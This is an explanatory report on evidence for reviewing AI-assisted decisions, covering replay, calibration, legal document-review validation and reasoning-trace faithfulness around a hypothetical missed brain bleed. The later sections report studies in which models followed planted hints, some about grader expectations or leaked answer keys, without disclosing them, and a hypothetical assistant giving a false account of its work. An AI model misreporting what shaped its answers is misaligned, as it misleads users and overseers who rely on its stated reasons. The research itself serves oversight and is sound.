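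In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of graphics chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). One reasoning model's replies diverged on more than 90% of a set of maths problems with a common 16-bit number format, but on only 2.2% with 32-bit numbers, which round much less. Across the 12 set-ups, the same model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points with the 16-bit format and zero with 32-bit numbers.

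Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues point to the many calculations that a chip runs in parallel, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. Its engineers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got the same answer each time. They think the order changes because a server handles several users' requests together, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. One person's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

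If the order depends on the batch, a provider could in principle reproduce a reply by recording the equipment, the software and how the server grouped the requests, whereas no log could make an exact replay possible if the order were random.

### What repeatable runs cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the result, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman came out the same. The new code was slower. A server that normally needed 26 seconds for 1,000 short replies took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, have built on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). But a different chip or software version can still give a different result, so an investigator would need to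 match those too.

Yuan and colleagues estimate that using 32-bit numbers throughout roughly doubles both memory use and running time. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits only for each calculation. This method needs 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version and is almost as repeatable.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines how a change in number format can prevent an exact replay. A provider may use one common 16-bit format on some servers and another elsewhere. Switching between the two on the same chip changed 49% to 100% of replies, depending on the model and the test. The paper warns that an auditor's copy of a model may fail to reproduce the log for this reason alone. The proposed remedy that needs the least computation recalculates in 32 bits only when the top candidates for the next word are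 nearly tied. It slows the model by less than 4% and raised the share of identical replies by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of chip, but it stopped helping when the server handled eight or more requests at once. The tests used fairly small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

A replay can produce different text and still give the same result. On a programming test, one model wrote identical code in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but both programs passed or both failed in 97.6% of cases. The same model was less consistent on maths word problems, where changing the format turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, for 19% of the prompts.

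A hospital or bank that only wants to know what its system said should save the text, which takes up very little space. Repeatable runs help reviewers check the log, because if a system always gives the same output for the same input, a replay that doesn't match is strong evidence that something in the record is wrong. Without that guarantee, a mismatch proves little. For example, if the log of a disputed conversation contains "New York City" but the system usually answers "Queens, New York", a single replay would probably not match, and a careless reviewer might accuse someone of editing the log.

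The reviewer should run the input many times and count how often the output appears. Even then, rare outputs are easy to miss. If an output occurs in 8 of 1,000 runs on average, the chance of never seeing it in 100 runs is about 45% (0.992^100). The reviewer would need 373 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Replay without the model

In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes open-source software of the same name that stores an AI agent's run as a folder of files, including the prompts, the model's replies and the results from its tools. The software then seals the folder if the user has switched sealing on. Seyedkazemi Ardebili accepts that models on other companies' servers change, and doesn't promise to reproduce their replies.

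NovaFabric's October 2026 release has five kinds of replay, three of which don't restart the agent's program. One only displays the record, one scores how similar the recorded replies are as text, and one, called "exact", checks whether the record contains what an exact rerun would require. The "mocked" kind restarts the program, but NovaFabric supplies the recorded reply whenever the program calls the model. The replay stops with an error if the program makes a call that has no recorded reply or leaves a recorded reply unused. The fifth kind, which is still experimental, substitutes a different reply to see what the program would have done with it.

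Mocked replay helps find faults in the software around a model. Suppose the model behind the hospital's report-drafting assistant replied "no bleed on last year's scan", and a faulty program cut this to "no bleed". Feeding the same reply through the program again would reproduce the cut. Mocked replay doesn't show how often the model makes mistakes, because the model never runs.

In an evaluation published in September 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili replayed ten scenarios without contacting a live model. But only two of ten agents that used tools finished, because the software did not yet supply recorded tool results. The October release can supply them for many tools, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the evaluation.

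### When the provider withdraws the model

A true replay requires the original weights, and for many language models only the provider has them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before a generally available model is withdrawn, at least three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. On November 18, 2025, OpenAI told customers that it would remove "chatgpt-4o-latest", and it did so on February 17, 2026. Configuration can disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on November 30, 2026, along with the platform where customers ran and kept their tests.

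Legal disputes take much longer than that. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs began asking for crash data four years after the crash. If a patient suing over a missed bleed took as long to request data, the vendor could have replaced the model several times by then.

A provider that withdraws a model from customers may keep its weights and still be able to run it for an investigator. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for continued access on dedicated equipment. Hospitals shouldn't depend on this, and their contracts could instead require the vendor to keep the weights and configuration of every version for as long as a patient can sue, or to deposit a copy with a third party. The cost is modest, because one copy per version covers every scan that version read. The hash in the deployment record would prevent anyone from passing off another file as the old model.

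A reviewer may also doubt that an interface is serving the model it names. They can test this by sending the same prompts many times to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing how often each reply occurs. If the trusted copy answers "Queens, New York" in 992 of 1,000 runs and the interface does so in only 900, chance can't explain the gap. But the provider may be serving the right weights, because a different number format or a busier server could shift the replies. The comparison is more convincing if both run in the same format under similar load, and if the differences go beyond wording.

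Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only compare the interface's replies with its earlier ones. This may reveal that something changed, but not what. The probabilities that a model assigns to each token would make small changes easier to detect, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't disclose them or let customers set the temperature. Any such test also applies only to the day it is run, so for it to be useful in a later review, someone has to run it regularly and date the results.

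This routine would be easy to set up for a bleed detector. The hospital could put the same 200 old scans through the detector every night and store the scores. At 3.8 seconds a scan, this would take under 13 minutes. An update would almost certainly change some of the scores, so the hospital would notice it the next morning even if the vendor hadn't announced it.

### Replaying the 02:10 scan

In the CT case, the reviewer should begin with the trail of changes. The vendor's release date is not enough, because the hospital may have installed the update later or on only one of two servers. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems could require an approval in the trail before any deployment. Under that rule, someone at the hospital would have had to approve the new version nine days before the scan, or sign a waiver for the missing tests, and either entry would show who decided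 and why.

If the vendor kept both versions, the investigator can run each of them on the scan. A bleed detector doesn't write its answer token by token, so a rounding difference has nothing to build on. It might change 0.9600 to 0.9601, which would matter only for a scan close to the reporting threshold. The replay should therefore match the log, and a mismatch is worth pursuing:

| Old version | New version | Likely explanation |
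|---|---|---|
| No bleed | No bleed | Both versions miss this bleed, so the update did not cause the error. |
| Bleed | No bleed | The update introduced the error on this scan. |
| No bleed | Bleed | The old version may still have been running that night. |
| Bleed | Bleed | The settings or images were different that night, or the log is wrong. |

Even a version that is better overall can miss a bleed that the old one found, so the second row would look bad for the vendor without showing that the update made the detector worse. To find that out, the investigator has to run both versions on many archived scans with known diagnoses. This is the most valuable use of replay, because it shows how often the system errs on scans like this one. But the investigator can't hold a result against the radiologist if nobody had it before 02:10.

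Even a replay that matches perfectly may have tested a different input, because the detector may have started before the scanner had sent all the images, whereas the replay would use the full set from the archive. A replay that returns "no bleed" with a score of 0.96 also confirms only what the detector computes from those images, not when the result reached the radiologist's screen or what appeared beside it.

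## What was known about the output's reliability

A replay can confirm that the detector gave the CT scan a score of 0.96, but not how far anyone should have trusted that number. People use the word "confidence" for at least four different quantities:

| Quantity | What it is | In the CT case |
|---|---|---|
| Internal probability | The number the model calculates before the software rounds or adjusts it | Perhaps 0.9583, in a log that the radiologist never sees |
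| Displayed score | The number on the screen | 0.96 |
| Confidence in words | Phrases such as "clearly" or "probably" | None from the detector, though a report-drafting assistant might write "clearly no bleed" |
| Measured error rate | How often outputs of this kind proved wrong in a test | 1 in 1,000, for the previous version |

The measured error rate matters most in judging whether the reliance was reasonable, because it is usually the best estimate of q in the checking formula. But it counts in judging the radiologist only if she knew it or should have looked it up. If the hospital had taught her that "no bleed" results with this score were wrong once in 1,000 times, a score of 0.96 was no reason for concern. If nobody had told her what the score meant, she had good reason to read it as a 4% chance of error and check the scan. The record therefore has to contain the score on her screen,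 the measured error rate, and whatever the vendor and hospital had told her about either.

### How 0.96 can go with 1 error in 1,000

A 4% chance of error is 40 times the measured rate, yet both figures can be correct, because bleeds are rare. Suppose the vendor trained the model on a set of scans in which half showed a bleed, so that it had plenty of examples to learn from. Among the scans in that set with a "no bleed" score of 0.96, there is one bleed for every 24 clear scans. But in a hospital where only one scan in 43 shows a bleed, there are 42 clear scans for each bleed:

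```
odds of a bleed = 1/24 × 1/42 = 1/1,008
```

This assumes bleeds look the same in both places. In Stockholm, where about one scan in 22 showed a bleed, the same calculation gives roughly 1 error in 500. The error rate doubles without any change to the software, so a hospital can't safely copy the rate from another hospital with different patients.

### Calibration

If a detector's scores are well calibrated, 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.80 should be correct. Suppose the vendor tested the detector's old version and got these 10,000 "no bleed" results:

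| Displayed score | Results | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7,000 | 2 | 99.97% |
| 0.96 | 2,000 | 2 | 99.9% |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 6 | 99.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 10 | 99.9% |

The scores are too low in every row. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and share correct across the rows, weighted by the number of results in each. Here it is 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points.

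Poorly calibrated scores can still be useful. Results with a score of 0.80 were wrong about 21 times as often as those with 0.99, so a busy radiologist would do well to check them first. Researchers measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The scores in the table have an AUC of 0.80, counting ties as half. If the detector had displayed 0.999 for every scan, it would have been perfectly calibrated on this test, but its AUC would have been 0.5 and nobody could have used the score to decide which scans to check.

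A vendor can recalibrate a model by testing it on cases held back from training and converting its scores to match the results. In the example, the software would then display 0.999 where it used to display 0.96. If the vendor did this a month after the missed bleed, a reviewer who opened the case in the current software would see 0.999 and might think the radiologist had been given almost perfect assurance. Or new tests might show that the updated model was wrong on one in ten results scored 0.96. The software might then display 0.90 with a warning, and the reviewer might think the radiologist had ignored that warning.

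Neither number existed at 02:10. The original score should stay in the record, and later corrections should go in separate, dated entries. The reviewer can use the corrections to find out how reliable the detector really was, and perhaps whether the hospital should have tested it sooner, but not to decide what the radiologist knew.

### Wrong "no bleed" results and false alarms

Detectors make two kinds of error, and each needs its own rate:

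```
false omission rate  = missed bleeds / all "no bleed" results
false discovery rate = false alarms / all "bleed" results
```

Because the radiologist had a "no bleed" result, whether her reliance was reasonable depends on the false omission rate, which is the share of "no bleed" results that are wrong. The first two rows below are for the prototype versions that Tombach and colleagues tested on scans of which about 10% showed a bleed. The last row is an estimate for the newer version in a hospital where only 2% did, assuming that it found the same share of bleeds as in the test and raised an alarm on the same share of clear scans.

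| | False omission rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | 2.6% (23 of 894) | 22% (22 of 102) |
| Newer version | 1.4% (12 of 861) | 33% (44 of 135) |
| Newer version, if 2% of scans showed a bleed | about 0.25% | about 73% |

The update made a "no bleed" result more reliable and a "bleed" result less reliable. In the hospital with fewer bleeds, most "bleed" results would be wrong, but only about one in 400 "no bleed" results would be.

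Vendors often quote sensitivity instead, which is the share of actual bleeds that a detector catches. The best detector in Stockholm missed almost 10% of the bleeds, but fewer than 0.5% of its "no bleed" results were wrong. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer would use the first figure to make the radiologist look careless, and her own lawyer would respond with the second.

### What users think a language model knows

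Most language models don't display a confidence score, so people judge how sure the model is from the way it writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well this works with 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects or trivia. Each question came with a model's answer and, usually, an explanation. Participants estimated the chance that the answer was right, without seeing the model's internal probability.

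The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, and they tended to overestimate how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure" and more if it began with "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at judging which answers were right.

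On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of these agreed with the model's. The answers that differed were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Few participants were experts, so someone working in their own field, such as a radiologist reading a head scan, might do better. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are also old by now.

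A reviewer of a case like this needs the whole explanation as the user saw it, because its length and tone may have affected her trust as much as its content. The vendor's log may also contain an internal probability that the software didn't show her. A low probability would not be evidence that her trust was unreasonable, but the reviewer could ask the vendor why it wasn't displayed.

### Confidence in current models

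Newer models can state their confidence as a number, and some do it well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that is 96% sure scores 0.0016 if it is right and 0.92 if it is wrong. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always said "25%" would average 0.1875.

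Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103 (lower is better), close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

Good results on one kind of question may not carry over to another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) asked six leading models to work out the age of a text's author. It found that for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so stated confidence mostly reflected which model had answered.

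Models do somewhat better at predicting their own success in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chance on each. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its estimates had an AUC of 0.714, which is useful for ranking problems but leaves many mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions. At that level, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least confident answers would also withhold more than half of its correct ones.

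Part of the problem may be how a model turns an internal estimate into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models hold well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers the explanation that a model learns how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do.

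If the hospital's report-drafting assistant wrote "95% certain", a reviewer therefore couldn't infer a 5% error rate from that alone. Someone would need to have tested that version on radiology reports, since its calibration on trivia or mathematics might be quite different.

### How courts treat machine-sorted documents

For more than a decade, lawyers have had to show that they could reasonably trust a machine's output. In an American lawsuit, each side must search its own files and hand over the documents the other side is entitled to see, a process called discovery, or e-discovery when the files are electronic. A large company may have millions of documents, so it often uses software to sort them, and its lawyers never read most of those the software discards. One of the lawyers must still sign the response, certifying that it is complete to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable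 inquiry. Like the radiologist, she puts her name to a machine's negative result, in this case that the discarded documents did not have to be handed over.

Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, gave the first judicial approval of computer-assisted document review in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012, on condition that lawyers designed a suitable process and tested its quality. In a later dispute between the mining companies Rio Tinto and Vale, Peck (2015) wrote in *Predictive Coding a.k.a. Computer Assisted Review* that it was "black letter law" that courts would let a party use such software if it wanted to. He said courts should not hold the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human readers. He declined to endorse any particular product, so a party can't rely on a tool's success in someone else's lawsuit.

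The usual test is to look for relevant documents among those discarded. *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2018) defines elusion as the fraction of discarded documents that are relevant. Elusion is the same measure as the false omission rate. The court did not require a perfect search, and it held that sampling the discarded documents was a reasonable and proportionate check, even where the parties had used only keywords.

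Suppose the software discards 100,000 documents and the lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 of them. They find 6 relevant ones:

```
elusion          = 6 / 1,500             = 0.4%
documents missed = 0.4% × 100,000        = 400
recall           = 3,600 / (3,600 + 400) = 90%
```

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Here the search had found 3,600 relevant documents. Recall and elusion have different denominators, so an elusion of 0.4% does not mean a recall of 99.6%.

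Because six is a small number, another sample might easily have contained three or ten. A standard 95% confidence interval puts elusion between about 0.18% and 0.87%. The software may therefore have missed between 180 and 870 documents, and recall could be anywhere from 81% to 95%. A lawyer who reported 90% recall without this range would overstate how precisely she knew it.

Lawyers often describe a sample as having "a margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level". *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) explains that this just means the sample contains 385 randomly chosen documents. The phrase is falsely reassuring when errors are rare, because 5% of 100,000 discarded documents is 5,000, more than the search found.

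### When the test itself misses errors

An elusion test checks only the discards. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who advises plaintiffs, gives an example in which people had read a million documents and the software had set aside four million more. A sample of the unread documents gave an estimated recall of 76%. But the human readers had wrongly rejected many relevant documents and accepted some irrelevant ones. When the accepted and rejected documents were sampled too, the estimate fell to 37%. ACEDS also cites a law firm's study from June 2026. The discards in that study gave an estimated recall of 100%, but an expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how anyone had classified the documents, put recall at 64%.

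Some courts now require the wider test. In a case about insulin prices, a New Jersey judge ordered a company to sample its full set of documents, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). She accepted a recall target of 70% or higher as reasonable at that stage.

The Stockholm study has a similar gap, because nobody reread the scans that everyone had called clear. A hospital that counts only the misses it later discovers will also underestimate its error rate. To measure it properly, someone would have to reread a random sample of scans without seeing the earlier results.

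The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Protocol Regarding Validation of Technology-Assisted Review ("TAR")*, from a 2020 case about blood-pressure drugs, shows how thoroughly parties can document such a test. It gives the software's exact version and requires a sample of 400 discarded documents for each batch. The company may stop searching a batch only if estimated recall is at least 80% and the sample contains nothing new or important. The plaintiffs can then choose up to 5,000 documents for an audit, including at least 1,000 that the software had excluded. The company's reviewers must swear that they didn't know how anyone had classified these documents before.

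The company set these rules before it knew the results, which makes them more convincing than a test designed after a complaint, but they don't remove every source of bias. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that a party shouldn't use one sample both to decide when to stop and to report how well the search did, because it will tend to stop when the sample happens to look good. A vendor who chose the detector's threshold and measured its error rate on the same scans would have the same problem.

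### Who gets to see the error rate

A party may have to test its software without having to disclose the results. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn used a generative AI tool to make the final decisions about which documents were relevant, while people checked samples. The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates and error rates. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) reports that the court refused in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency. The court treated the tool like earlier sorting software. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that the ruling comes from a magistrate judge and doesn't bind other courts.

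In another case in the same district, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the parties had agreed in advance to exchange their prompts, validation figures and elusion rates. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) concludes that anyone who wants to see such figures should negotiate for them at the outset. A hospital could negotiate for them in its contract with the vendor, but a patient has no such contract and may struggle to identify a specific deficiency in a detector whose error rate he has never seen.

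### Could a score do more harm than good?

People can defer to a machine even when it gives no confidence score. Participants in the Steyvers experiments followed the model on most questions without seeing one. A score might still encourage deference, since a radiologist who sees "0.96" may stop looking for herself, whereas a bare "no bleed" might leave her more alert.

This is also an objection to displaying the score, not to recording it. A hospital could record the score without displaying it, but its radiologists would then lose a way to pick out the riskier results. It could instead display the measured error rate with its source, such as "1 in 1,000 wrong in tests of the previous version". This would be harder to misread than 0.96 and would alert the radiologist to the change of version. But it might not improve her decisions. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the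 model's internal probability, people became better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers were no more accurate.

In *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024) want developers to build in confidence estimates to help meet the European Union's AI Act, including its rules on record-keeping and human oversight. They note that overall accuracy doesn't show what kinds of errors a system makes or how severe they are. The common methods they describe involve running several models, or one model many times, and treating disagreement between the outputs as a sign of doubt. Running five models takes about five times the computation of running one, which may be manageable for a bleed detector but not for a large language model.

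### When nobody has measured the local rate

A more serious objection is that hospitals seldom know how often a system is wrong on their own patients. Rare errors take a lot of data to measure. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues explain a shortcut called the rule of three in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. If a random sample of n results contains no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. To show that no more than 1 in 1,000 "no bleed" results is wrong, a hospital would have to reread 3,000 of them and find no misses.

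That is far more than the 240 slow readings that testing the update was worth in the CT example, unless the hospital uses old scans with known diagnoses. Hospitals with the same version could also pool their results if they allowed for differences in how common bleeds are among their patients.

If nobody has measured the system's reliability at this hospital, the record should contain "not measured at this hospital" and the best figure that was available instead. The hospital is mainly responsible for the missing measurement, since a radiologist can't run a study during a night shift.

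Reviewers also need the raw counts behind the vendor's figure. If "1 in 1,000" came from 4 errors in 4,000 results, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 390. That range includes the break-even rate in the CT example, 1 in 800, so the test could not show whether a check was worth making. Even with 40 errors in 40,000 results, the interval would run from about 1 in 1,360 to 1 in 735, which still includes the break-even rate. The radiologist could still act on the best estimate, but a hospital that had seen the counts would have known how little data it was based on.

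## Whether the AI's stated reasons count as evidence

An error rate, even a precise one, can't explain why a system was wrong on one occasion. Many AI systems give reasons for their outputs, which a reviewer may want to use, but those reasons can be false. The bleed detector gives no reasons. The report-drafting assistant that copied "no bleed" from last year's report might add "Compared with last year's scan, no new bright areas" below those words, even though it had never opened the new images.

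The sentence is good evidence of what the radiologist had in front of her. It gave her some reason to trust the draft, which the reviewer has to take into account even though the sentence was false. But it is no evidence of why the assistant wrote "no bleed". A reviewer who believed it would look for a fault in how the assistant compares images, when the fault lay in how it handled an old report. An independent log of the assistant's actions would expose the error, because it would contain no request for the new images.

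Conversely, the assistant's reasoning trace might accurately describe the copying, but if the software never displayed the trace, it is not evidence of what the radiologist knew.

A trace is called faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires that the steps in the text affect the conclusion, and warns that a trace can persuade people even if they don't.

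### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its trace mentions the hint.

Anthropic used six kinds of hint in its 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long and detailed trace may still omit what changed the answer.

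Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases the model adopted it. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
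| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the target option to the top of the list, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. The first two rows are the closest to hospital work, where an assistant constantly encounters earlier reports and senior colleagues' opinions. These influences were the ones most often missing from the traces.

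These percentages depend partly on how they were measured, so a reviewer shouldn't treat any of them as a fixed property of a model. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that the difference may come from his more explicit hints, his broader criterion and changes to the model in the meantime. When he classified the same traces by another method, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. He also asked each question only once without a hint, so some models may have switched answers by chance, in which case there was no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

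Developers' accounts of newer models differ. Anthropic considers Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning a good reflection of what the model goes on to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither statement gives a reviewer an error rate for reasoning traces about radiology reports.

### The trace and the answer are separate records

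A model may mention an influence in its trace and leave it out of the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

A keyword search found mentions of the hint in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and in none of its 819 answers. The search is crude, since a model can mention a hint without using it or refer to it in words the search misses. But the gap is large enough that a hospital should store the trace and the answer separately and record which of them the radiologist could see. If the draft contained only "no bleed" and that was wrong, a trace containing "last year's report found no bleed, so I'll use that" might help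 explain the mistake.

Many customers never receive the model's reasoning trace. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. OpenAI charged for thousands of reasoning tokens but never disclosed the raw reasoning. It could return a short summary instead, but the summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the set-up.

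A hospital that wants traces has to ask the vendor whether it keeps them, in what form and for how long. The record should show whether the stored text is the raw trace, a summary, or an explanation the model wrote afterwards. If the provider returned nothing, the record should show that too.

### When a trace is more informative

Text in a model's reasoning trace can change its answer. For *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into models' traces to discourage an item that normally appeared in over 99% of their answers. The item then appeared in fewer than 15% of the Qwen models' answers, and in 26% or 44% of DeepSeek-R1's, depending on the wording of the inserted text.

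It is harder to tell which parts of a trace mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting small models from each step of a trace and letting them finish 50 times:

```
importance of a step = share of runs that reach the original answer
                       when restarted just after the step
                     − share that reach it when restarted just before
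```

While solving a geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the set-up, and later that it might have misplaced a point. The first remark made no difference, but the second led the model to a sign error and raised its chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%, even though the two remarks look equally important.

In one model's traces, fewer than 2% of steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Other language models were poor at identifying these steps from the text, even after special training, particularly when the answer was right. A human investigator reading the same text may do no better.

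Traces for difficult competition mathematics almost always contained at least one step that mattered, while those for school-level problems often had none. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of the trace to the difficulty of the task. In a test on moral disputes, 58% of ordinary traces had a step that mattered, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested a verdict. Copying a finding from an old report is more like following a suggestion than solving a hard problem, so an investigator might learn little from the assistant's trace.

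Reviews mostly concern wrong outputs, and software can't yet tell whether the reasoning a model gave for a wrong output reflects how it reached it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared automatic measures of this faithfulness with human judgements. The measures had some value when the model's answer was right, but none did detectably better than chance when it was wrong.

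If a trace never mentions last year's report, how strongly that suggests the report had no influence on the draft depends on how often traces mention real influences. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking it equally likely that the report did or didn't influence the draft, and that a trace never mentions a document that had no influence. If traces mention 25% of real influences, the omission lowers the probability that the report had an influence only from 50% to 43% (0.75/1.75). If they mention 90%, the probability falls to 9% (0.10/1.10). Without a test of that model on similar work, nobody knows whether the omission is very weak evidence or quite strong evidence.

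### Explanations that a person can check

An explanation may still have been useful to the radiologist even if it was unfaithful. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation of a single decision should be judged by whether it helps the person verify the answer. Their example is an AI that claims there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Anyone can check the path by following it with a finger, regardless of how the AI found it. A faithful list of the thousands of weights behind a prediction would not help a person verify it.

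Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies of people who made decisions with an AI's advice. The explanation allowed verification in only five, and in those five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They also did better together in three other cases, but in those they did so even when the person saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern fits the theory well, though Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the results were published.

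A valid path proves that the maze can be solved, but a faulty path doesn't prove that it can't. This limit matters in the CT case. If a detector reports a bleed and marks the place, the radiologist can look there, but if it reports "no bleed", she has to examine the whole scan.

Software could still make the check easier, for example by listing the images on which the detector came closest to reporting a bleed. By the checking formula, a slow reading of the whole scan wasn't worth the effort at an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Suppose that looking at the listed images takes 0.3 times the effort of a slow reading and would catch 60% of the missed bleeds. That check is worth 0.001 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 0.6, which is more than 0.3, so she should make it. A more useful explanation can therefore make it harder to defend someone who ignored it.

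### What later experiments found

Recent experiments mostly support Fok and Weld's doubts about explanations that people can't verify. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants could not check the answers. Reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards made them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Only the format the study calls a dual explanation helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

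In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sources seem to affect reliance differently from explanations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Citations of sources, and visible contradictions in wrong explanations, were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, and those who used its explanations tended to trust it more. People may have checked the evidence because they already distrusted the AI. One participant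 said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

Even good evidence may not change how much people rely on an AI. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in an AI's answer to the evidence for it in scholarly papers. The 26 participants trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they didn't rely on it significantly less. The study was small, and several participants did little editing because they were short of time, as a radiologist on a night shift would be.

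### Keep what someone could have checked

A hospital should therefore store the material behind the assistant's reasons as well as the prose. For the draft in the CT case, that means:

| Wording in the draft | What to keep |
|---|---|
| "Compared with last year's scan" | Which images the assistant opened, and when |
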